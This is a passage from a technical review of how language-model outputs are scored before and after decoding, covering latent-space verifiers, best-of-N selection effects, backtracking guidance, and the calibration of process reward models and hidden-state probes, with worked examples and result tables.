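These times have the same form as the computation formula. VHS takes about 101 milliseconds per candidate, plus 161 to finish the winner, while the usual method takes 277 per candidate. The paper's headline saving of 63.3% is for scoring one candidate without turning it into an image. The saving in actual use approaches that figure only as the number of candidates grows.

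Bucciarelli and colleagues then gave both verifiers the same amount of time on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Generating a single image with no verifier scored 71.6%. In 550 milliseconds, the usual verifier chose between two images and scored 75.4%, while VHS chose among four and scored 78.1%. In 1,650 milliseconds, the usual verifier chose among 6 images and scored 80.4%, while VHS chose among 15 and scored 80.9%. VHS's advantage shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.5 as both methods got more candidates.

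Scoring too early removed the benefit. With a limit of 1,100 milliseconds, a verifier that read layer 7 scored 80.5%, while one that read layer 1 scored 71.3%, no better than a single unselected image. Reading layer 19, close to the end, gave 76.5%. VHS also did less well with a second generator, PixArt-α-DMD. It cut verification time by about half, but at equal time its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below the usual verifier's to 0.5 points above it.

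These image results are not evidence about reasoning. SANA-Sprint makes no random choices after layer 7, so the hidden states already determine the image, and VHS scores a finished candidate that has not yet been displayed. After a language model chooses a strategy, it still has to sample hundreds of tokens, any of which can introduce an error. Matching an image to a description also doesn't involve checking a chain of deductions.

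### How selection exploits a verifier's mistakes

Early scoring reduces the computation needed per candidate, which encourages people to sample more candidates. With an imperfect verifier, sampling more can lower accuracy. Suppose half of all candidates are right, and the verifier scores every right one 0.9. It scores 98% of the wrong ones 0.5 and overrates the other 2% at 0.95, so its AUROC is 0.98. Best-of-N picks a right candidate if the sample contains at least one right candidate and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

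| Candidates | 1 | 6 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 50% | 93% | 82% | 37% |

With 100 candidates, this excellent verifier does worse than no verifier. Real errors are less regular, but a larger sample generally gives more chances for a wrong candidate to get the top score. The random acceptance rule in Latent Thinking Optimization is meant to limit this problem.

Weighted voting would solve this problem in the example, since about 50 right candidates with the same answer would easily outweigh one or two overrated wrong ones. But a vote needs all the answers, and a system that scores before decoding produces only one, so it can't use voting to protect against its verifier's mistakes.

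Search over unfinished candidates risks discarding a good one too soon. If a beam search keeps the best trajectory with probability 0.95 at each of six thoughts, that trajectory survives to the end only 74% of the time. You and colleagues suspect that this premature pruning occurs in LatentRM's beam search. Waiting until the latent phase ends to choose among candidates avoids the repeated pruning, and adds little computation when latent steps require little compared with generating text.

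### Guidance that can go back

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied mathematically what happens when an imperfect verifier guides every token. Their ideal verifier is a value function. When a solution is simply right or wrong, this gives the probability that the model will succeed if it continues from a partial solution on its own. The system picks each next token with probability proportional to

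(the model's probability for the token) × (the value after adding it)

If the values are exact, this removes the wrong solutions without changing the mix of correct ones, as VGSC does in theory.

Small errors in the values can add up. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks letters at random from a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. If the verifier overrates every string that ends in a by 10%, the system picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Nobody would notice this in a string of 10 letters, but a string of 10,000 would have about 5,238 a's, whereas a typical correct string has 5,000, give or take 50. The strings are all still correct, but they no longer resemble a fair sample of correct strings. In this example, the distortion grows with the square root of the length.

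In another example from the same paper, the verifier's values are always one token out of date. It gives every possible next token the same value, so it is useless for choosing among them. But that value shows whether the previous token was a good choice, so a system that could backtrack would benefit from it.

This is the idea behind their algorithm, VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. The weight for adding a token is the product above, and the weight for deleting the latest token is the value of the current text. With exact values, the weights for all possible additions sum to the current value, so VGB goes forward and back equally often. If the current value is 0.5 but the possible continuations average only 0.2, VGB goes back with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%. (It also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.)

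Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids the build-up of errors if every value is within a constant factor of the truth and the system can check finished solutions exactly. However, the number of moves grows at least with the square of the solution's length. For a 400-token solution, that means 160,000 moves before constant factors, equal to the number of tokens in 400 complete solutions. Treating each whole step as a single move would reduce this number. In experiments on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing short Python tests, VGB generally came closer to the intended distribution than guidance without backtracking, but it usually required more computation.

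A system that uses one pre-decoding score to pick a strategy avoids this build-up because it applies the score only once, but it cannot recover if the score was wrong. The proof requires an exact final check, which points to the same weakness, since even good early guidance leaves the finished solution unverified.

### Changing the vectors instead of choosing among them

A score can also guide a search that changes the latent vectors themselves. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with LatentSeek. The model first writes an ordinary solution, and LatentSeek takes the hidden states behind its opening tokens, for example the first 20%. In each round, LatentSeek adjusts these vectors and decodes them into tokens, then the same model completes the solution and grades it. LatentSeek stops when the grade is high enough or after a maximum number of rounds, typically ten.

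LatentSeek searches in latent space but scores finished text, so every round requires generating and grading a complete solution. It averages only about one round per problem because it often accepts the first solution. A test that replaced the model's own grades with the answer key showed that the quality of the grading limits the results. The table gives accuracy averaged over five models and two prompts.

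| Benchmark | Model grades itself | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 57.8 | 75.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.6 | 13.0 |

When the model grades its own answers, the search misses many right answers it could reach, because the model either accepts a wrong answer first or grades a right one as wrong. On GSM8K, the model graded about 83% of the solutions correctly.

With the answer key and up to 256 rounds, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 82.8% of MATH-500, after an average of 62 rounds. Li and colleagues compare this with a text search that used process reward models and scored 81.8% with 256 samples, and conclude that searching latent space is more efficient. The comparison isn't fair, because the text search had no answer key for deciding when to stop. The 82.8% is closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user could get.

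Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, avoid writing text during the search. Their method, LTPO, adds a few placeholder tokens to the prompt and adjusts their vectors h. At each step, it adds random noise ε with variance σ², runs the model once, and computes a reward R from the model's next-token predictions at those positions. It then updates the vectors:

h ← h + η R ε / σ²

Here η is the step size, and noise with a higher reward moves the vectors further. After about 20 steps, the model generates one solution from the vectors with the highest reward.

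The reward measures confidence as the average of −log P over the k most likely tokens. For k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, so the reward is higher when one token dominates. It is computed before decoding and can differ between candidate vectors for the same question.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a control with placeholder tokens that LTPO did not adjust. LatentSeek's row is for the better of its two prompts on GSM8K.

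| Method | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, seconds | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 76.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 62.6 |
| Unadjusted placeholders | 80.7 | not reported | 10.0 | not reported |
| LTPO | 81.3 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 31.8 |
| LatentSeek | 83.7 | 61.8 | 3.3 | 1,002.3 |

LTPO, which scores vectors inside its search loop, takes no longer than ordinary written reasoning. On AIME problems it takes half as long, presumably because the model then writes less. LatentSeek takes 11 to 16 times as long as written reasoning because it scores text inside its loop instead.

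The accuracy gains from LTPO's score are less impressive. On GSM8K, LTPO beats written reasoning by 4.4 points, but the unadjusted placeholders already provide 3.8 of those points. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, LTPO solved five and the unadjusted placeholders solved three. Adjusting the placeholders raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 2.4 to 3.8 points for each of four models, but these averages give the two small AIME sets as much weight as GSM8K.

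Some evidence suggests that the confidence score helps distinguish between attempts at the same question. On a set of elementary word problems, writing from the vectors with the highest reward consistently beat writing from the last ones. But extra steps brought diminishing returns, and Ye and colleagues suggest that confidence may become a less reliable guide to correctness as the search continues. This would be another case of selection favoring candidates that the verifier mistakenly scores highly, with each step acting as another candidate. Ye and colleagues don't report how well the reward separates right from wrong attempts at the same question.

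### Screening early and grading the text

Early and late scores catch different failures, so a system could use both. In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, a perfect grader choosing between one solution from each strategy reaches an accuracy of 0.88. If a perfect early scorer first picks the better strategy, and the grader chooses between two solutions written with it, accuracy rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for the same amount of writing.

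The early scorer doesn't have to be perfect to help. If it picks the weaker strategy, accuracy is still 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If it picks the better strategy with probability q, overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32q, which exceeds 0.88 when q is above 0.75. This threshold is lower with a weaker grader, which gains more from having mostly good candidates to choose from. If the grader picks the right solution in only 70% of mixed pairs, screening helps once q is above 0.59.

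This calculation assumes that 0.8 is the success rate on this particular question. If a strategy always works on 80% of questions and never on the rest, a second solution using the same strategy adds nothing. Trying both strategies is then safer, so a screening system should keep some variety unless its scores are reliable for individual questions.

Screening also reduces the computation needed to use a large verifier. Suppose a lightweight early scorer keeps 4 of 16 latent trajectories, the model writes a 400-token solution from each, and a text verifier as large as the generator grades them. The total is 96 + 4 × 400 × 2 = 3,296 units, about a quarter of the 12,800 needed to write and grade all 16.

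Qu (2026) tested a similar division of labour on individual steps in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*. A model proposes several next steps for a mathematics problem, each as an operation with its arguments. Fixed rules discard steps that can't apply, such as those with undefined symbols. A lightweight score based on a language model's vectors ranks the rest, and a compute-intensive verifier checks only the top few. On MATH, the system was more accurate than best-of-N, majority voting and beam search, and made 44% fewer verifier calls.

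Only the verifier accepts steps in this design, so the low-compute score can't approve a bad one. The main risk is that the score leaves a good step off the shortlist, so it needs to rank good steps near the top but not necessarily first. The number of checks depends on how widely the scores are spread. Qu treats a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty, which is debatable because it can also mean that one step is clearly ahead.

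Qu's system ranks proposed steps after they are written, so it saves verification but not writing. To save both, the ranking would have to come before the text. LTPO could be used to test this, because it already scores about 20 sets of vectors for each question before the model writes a long solution. The model could write a solution from each of the four highest-scoring sets, instead of only the top one, and a process reward model could choose among them. Comparing the result with four solutions written from randomly chosen sets would show whether the early score had helped.

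## Whether the scores are calibrated probabilities

A system needs only the order of the scores to pick the best of several candidates. But deciding how many candidates to produce, when to give up on a question and how far to trust the chosen answer depends on the scores' values, so the scores need to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed success rates.

### Ten candidates and three verifiers

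The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its candidates that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share right in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of candidates in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

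Brier = (1/n) Σ (s − y)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose five of ten candidates are right, and three verifiers score them.

| Verifier | Scores of the five right candidates | Scores of the five wrong candidates | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Inflated | all 0.95 | all 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
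| Constant | all 0.5 | all 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The graded verifier scores five candidates 0.8, of which four are right, and five candidates 0.2, of which one is right. Its ECE is zero because each score equals the fraction of candidates with that score that are right. Its Brier score is above zero because each candidate's score differs from the outcome, which is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong, by 0.2 or 0.8.

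The inflated verifier ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the candidates it scores 0.85 never succeed. Replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0 removes the calibration error and keeps the ranking. The constant verifier is perfectly calibrated but gives every candidate the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them, even after relabelling. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that ECE can reward this kind of collapse, because a verifier that always returns a dataset's average success rate has an ECE of zero on that dataset. A good Brier score is harder to get because it also depends on how well the scores separate right from wrong.

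Small samples inflate ECE. If five candidates each have a true success rate of 0.8, the chance that exactly four succeed is only 41%, so even a perfectly calibrated verifier will usually appear miscalibrated on a sample of five or ten candidates.

Best-of-N picks the same answer after any change to the scores that preserves their order, but under other selection rules the answer can change. In a weighted vote, two wrong candidates that agree and score 0.4 each beat a right one that scores 0.7, by 0.8 to 0.7. Squaring every score keeps the order, but the right answer then wins by 0.49 to 0.32. Latent Thinking Optimization (Du et al.) accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on how far its score falls below the top score, so compressing the scores makes the choice more random.

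Routing needs calibration most of all, because it compares scores from different probes. The router of Lugoloobi and colleagues maximises predicted success minus a cost term. If the cheap model's probe gives 0.70 when the true success rate is 0.50, the router can choose that model over an expensive one with a true success rate of 0.75.

### What each training loss aims at

Training a verifier with cross-entropy on outcomes pushes its scores toward the probability that a solution is correct. Suppose a verifier can't tell a group of solutions apart, and 70% of them are right. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it scores them all 0.7. Scoring them all 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76. Squared error is also lowest at a score of 0.7. Du and colleagues train their latent classifier with cross-entropy. Lugoloobi and colleagues use cross-entropy for probes that predict a single outcome and squared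 error for probes that predict a success rate. All these scores can therefore be calibrated in principle, though limited data and overfitting can distort them.

Calibration depends on the labels as much as on the loss. A hard label marks a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds, so with eight rollouts that each succeed 30% of the time, the step is marked good 94% of the time. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the step 0.94, which is calibrated for the label but far above the 30% chance that a single attempt succeeds.

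LatentRM's softmax doesn't aim at a probability of success, because adding a constant c to the scores of all the candidates for a question changes nothing:

exp(r_n + c) / Σ exp(r_m + c) = exp(r_n) / Σ exp(r_m)

Two candidates that score 3.1 and 2.0 get softmax shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do two that score −2.0 and −3.1. The loss is the same in both cases, so nothing in training ties the level of the scores to how hard the question is. Scores of 2.0 on one question and −2.0 on another therefore don't reliably show which attempt is likelier to succeed. The shares aren't probabilities of success either, because they always add up to 1, even when every candidate is almost certain to fail. The pairwise loss that Li and Zhu use for HSRM also leaves the level of the scores undetermined, since it depends only on the differences between them.

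A single correction fitted to all questions can't fully repair this, because the unknown constant may differ from question to question. What is missing is the average success rate for the question, which is what a question-only probe predicts. At the minimum of LatentRM's loss, each candidate's share is proportional to its success rate. With N candidates, shares p_n and a predicted average success rate m, the estimate for candidate n is therefore

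N × m × p_n

For shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.2 when m = 0.4, and 0.06 and 0.02 when m = 0.04. Errors in the shares or in m could push an estimate above 1, so the method would need testing before anyone relied on it. But it makes the question-only probe, which can't rank attempts, useful alongside a verifier that can.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose eight candidates each succeed with probability 0.5, and a verifier's scores equal 0.5 plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the eight averages about 0.64, and the candidate that gets it still succeeds only half the time. The highest score averages 0.68 with 16 candidates and 0.73 with 64. A system that picks the strategy with the highest predicted success rate before generating any text overestimates that strategy's success rate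 in the same way.

These scores were right on average but not calibrated, since candidates that scored 0.64 succeeded only half the time even before selection. A calibrated verifier would have given them all 0.5. However, ordinary calibration is not enough to protect against the problem.

A verifier's scores can be calibrated across all attempts but too high for the attempts selected by best-of-n. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy, so that every attempt succeeds, and half are impossible. The verifier randomly scores each attempt 0.8 or 0.2, with an 80% chance of 0.8 on easy questions and a 20% chance on impossible ones. Across all attempts, 80% of those scored 0.8 succeed, as do 20% of those scored 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the highest-scoring of eight attempts is then selected for each question, it almost always has a score of 0.8 on easy questions,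 and it has that score 83% of the time on impossible ones. As a result, only 55% of the selected attempts that score 0.8 are right.

The other seven scores would have given this away. If one attempt scores 0.8 and seven score 0.2, the question is almost certainly impossible, and the 0.8 is a fluke. Calibration survives selection if each score is the probability of success given all the candidates' scores:

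P(candidate n is right | s_1, …, s_N) = s_n for every n

Under this condition, any rule that chooses by the scores alone picks a candidate whose score is right on average. A verifier that scores each candidate in isolation usually can't meet it.

Two other remedies require fewer resources. One is to collect the winners' scores from past questions, check how often those winners were right, and fit a correction. The correction holds only for the same N, selection rule and mix of questions. The other is to score the winner again with a second verifier whose errors are independent of the first one's. In the example with normal noise, the second score would average 0.5.

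### How far process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for six generators. They sampled eight solutions to each question, truncated each solution after every step, and sampled eight completions of each partial solution. They compared the PRM's score for each partial solution with the share of its completions that succeeded.

They also fine-tuned the PRM separately for each generator, using completions for 500 MATH training questions. The table gives ECE before and after fine-tuning. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, and none of the fine-tuning data came from it.

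| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

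The PRM's errors are almost all overestimates. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates account for 0.402 of the 0.414 Brier score. The PRM can't adjust its scores to the generator because it receives only the text.

Part of the gap arises because the correctness of a step is different from eventual success. The Alibaba team behind this PRM filtered its labels to reflect whether each step is correct. The table therefore shows that the PRM's scores predict success poorly, but it doesn't show whether they are also poor estimates of step correctness.

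A verifier that always gives a score near zero would match the 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B, because that model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems.

Brier scores from this study also aren't comparable with those from studies that use single outcomes. A perfect forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 when the outcome is one right or wrong answer, but about 0.03 on average when it is a success rate over eight rollouts.

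Overestimation does real damage when the score sets the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, the rule allows 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. If the verifier's score is 0.9 but the true rate is 0.3, the rule allows two attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct is only 51%.

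Park and colleagues applied this rule to the PRM's score for the bare question, before any solution existed. With the original PRM and a limit of 64, the rule allowed an average of 1.04 attempts on MATH500 for every generator. It allows a single attempt only if p is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have scored nearly every question that high. Accuracy stayed at the level of a single attempt. With the fine-tuned PRM, the rule used 31% of the full budget for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for 64 attempts at every question. This is good evidence that a pre-decoding score can be useful once it is calibrated, although on AIME the rule still used 91% to 100% of the budget.

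### Low estimates for cautious decisions

Standard recalibration methods didn't work well on AIME. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning each apply one fixed mapping to every score. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8 on MATH and 0.2 on AIME, no single mapping can be right for both. Park and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small part of the PRM so that the correction could depend on the question and the step.

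They also changed the prediction from a single number to three quantiles of the success rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. The loss for quantile β, with estimate r and observed success rate p, is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

For β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The loss is lowest when the true rate falls below r 10% of the time, so r acts as a cautious lower estimate. The budget rule used this estimate.

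Caution is useful because even a calibrated average can give the wrong budget. Suppose an attempt's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and a verifier can't distinguish the two cases. The average of 0.5 is calibrated, and the rule allows 7 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. But at a rate of 0.1, all 7 attempts fail 48% of the time, so the real chance is 76%. Reaching 99% takes 38 attempts.

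Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, average the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution. Their method uses optimal transport, a technique for mapping one distribution onto another, to learn a curve that gives any quantile. Because the curve can only rise, the 80% quantile can't fall below the 70% one, as it can when quantiles are learned separately.

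On AIME, Ma and colleagues' correction reduced ECE for all six generators but left it between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of them. With Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM, ECE stayed below 0.10. The comparison is rough because the two studies report quite different starting errors for the same PRM and generator (0.77 and 0.51 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), but it suggests that adapting the PRM itself transfers better than adding a correction on top of its hidden states. Ma and colleagues' correction beat quantile regression in most of their own comparisons. However, they implemented quantile regression as a single linear layer on stored hidden states, which is weaker than the original. Their MATH500 results look better, but they include problems used in training.

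### Scores from hidden states

Du and colleagues judge their latent classifier by AUROC and accuracy, and Lugoloobi and colleagues judge their probes by AUROC and rank correlation. None of these metrics measures calibration, so it remains an open question whether scores from latent trajectories or question-only probes are calibrated.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on the calibration of scores computed from the hidden states of finished answers. It compares a PRM with a small probe that reads the last hidden state of an answer. It also introduces a multi-sequence verifier (MSV), which reads the hidden states of all N answers together. One transformer layer passes information between the answers, with separate channels for answers that agree. The MSV also receives the share of candidates that agree with each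 answer. It is the natural design for meeting the condition on selection, because each score can depend on the other candidates.

Kim and colleagues trained the probe and MSV with cross-entropy on answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, for all answers before any selection.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
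| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.781 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.883 | 0.216 |
| Probe | 0.884 | 0.121 |
| Probe, with weighted voting over 4 answers | 0.825 | 0.331 |
| MSV, 4 answers | 0.899 | 0.127 |
| MSV, 16 answers | 0.911 | 0.127 |

The probe and the PRM rank equally well, but the PRM's calibration error is almost twice as large. This doesn't prove that hidden states give better probabilities than text, because the probe was trained on this generator's successes and failures, while the PRM was used off the shelf. Park and colleagues showed how much fitting a PRM to its generator can help.

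Weighted voting makes the probe's calibration much worse because it rescales the scores so that the different answers' scores add up to 1. The model gets only 24% of these problems right per attempt, so all four answers are often wrong, but their rescaled scores still add up to 1. LatentRM's softmax shares aren't probabilities of success for the same reason.

MSV's advantage is mostly in ranking. On Omni-MATH its ECE is no better than the probe's, though it varies less between training runs. On AIME problems with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, reading 64 answers together instead of one at a time lowered the Brier score from 0.077 to 0.051 and raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.986, but it also raised ECE from 0.044 to 0.064. The Brier score improved here because right answers were better separated from wrong ones, although Kim and colleagues describe the lower Brier scores as better calibration.

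The results after selection are closer to what the theory predicts. On MATH, as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 64, the accuracy of the probe's chosen answers rose from 72.0% to 74.3%, but the Brier score of its confidence in those answers got 27% worse. The Brier score got 33% worse for a version of MSV that scores each answer alone, and stayed level for the full MSV, which compares the candidates. It also stayed level for the PRM, which shows that a stable Brier score alone doesn't prove good calibration.

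Even MSV is somewhat affected. On Omni-MATH with 16 candidates, its ECE rises from 0.127 over all answers to 0.178 over the chosen ones. On MATH the change is negligible, from 0.113 to 0.116. In both cases, its confidence in a chosen answer is useful but still off by more than ten percentage points on average.

Kim and colleagues also used a version of MSV to stop generation as soon as any intermediate answer scores above a threshold. With 64 solutions and an intermediate answer roughly every 200 tokens, the verifier may score hundreds of answers per question, and a single overrated answer is enough to end the search. Even so, MSV matched the best accuracy of the single-answer verifiers on MATH with less than half the tokens.

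Another approach is to measure how unsure the verifier is of its own verdict. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter model write ten critiques of each solution step, each ending in a verdict. They averaged the verdict probabilities to get p, the probability that the step contains an error, and computed the entropy

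H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy of the critiques' verdicts is 0.69 when they are evenly split and 0.33 when 90% of them agree. Using the entropy to detect the verifier's mistaken verdicts gave an AUROC of 0.68 on 1,152 steps from PRM800K. Asking the model how likely its verdict was to be true gave an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An entropy threshold could pick out doubtful steps for a person to check, but this AUROC doesn't show how often a verdict with a given entropy is wrong. It measures only how well entropy ranks wrong verdicts above correct ones. The verifier was also weak on this sample. About 79% of its verdicts were right, while accepting every step would have been right 89% of the time, because only 11% of steps contained errors.

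### New tasks, generators and sampling settings

Calibration belongs to a verifier together with the questions, the generator and the way it samples. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. With r for the score, q₁ for the success rate of the model that produced the training rollouts and q₂ for that of the model now in use,

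r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose a PRM scores a partial solution 0.85. The model used to label the PRM's training data would finish that solution correctly 80% of the time, and the new model would finish it correctly 40% of the time. The score is therefore 0.45 too high for the new model. Only 0.05 of that error arises because the PRM didn't fit its training data perfectly. The other 0.40 is the difference between the two models, so more data labeled with the first model can't remove it.

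Qiao and colleagues observed both parts in a PRM for problems with images. When the generator matched the training data, the PRM's errors on familiar problems centred on zero, but its errors on an unfamiliar geometry set were much larger. When a weaker model did the completions, the PRM overestimated success on both kinds of problem, and more so on the unfamiliar ones.

Their remedy gives the PRM several prediction heads and learns how to weight them for each input. It then shifts weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is that head's prediction. With β = 0.4, two equally weighted heads that predict 0.9 and 0.5 get a combined score of 0.61 instead of 0.70. Averaged over four benchmarks, ECE dropped from 0.257 to 0.186, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%.

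The downward shift doesn't quite fit the problem it is meant to solve. It does nothing when the heads agree, and heads that all learned from a strong generator's rollouts may well agree on a score that is too high for a weak generator. If the new generator is stronger than the old one, the shift makes the estimates worse. The same experiments also show that a model with worse calibration can select better answers. BetaPRM, a rival method that predicts a distribution of success rates, had a worse average ECE than the standard PRM (0.286) but picked slightly better answers (55.7%).

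A change in the share of right answers is enough to make a probe's probabilities inaccurate, even if it still ranks questions well. Afzal and colleagues balanced their data so that half the answers were right, although Llama solved only 22% of the original Olympiad problems. Suppose a probe calibrated on the balanced data gives a question a probability of 0.7, which is odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. For the original problems, those odds must be multiplied by 0.22/0.78, which gives 0.66, or a probability of 0.40. This correction assumes that balancing changed only the proportions of right and wrong answers.

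Sampling settings affect calibration in the same way. Dropout lowers Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K by about five points, so a predictor calibrated on runs without dropout would overestimate accuracy on runs with it by about that much on average.

Collecting new labels from the new setting is the most dependable way to restore calibration, and it may not take many labels. On AIME, the probe that Kim and colleagues trained had a Brier score of 0.083 with 56 training problems, 0.081 with 224 and 0.081 with 448, using 64 answers to each problem. However, labeling those answers requires someone to know which are right.
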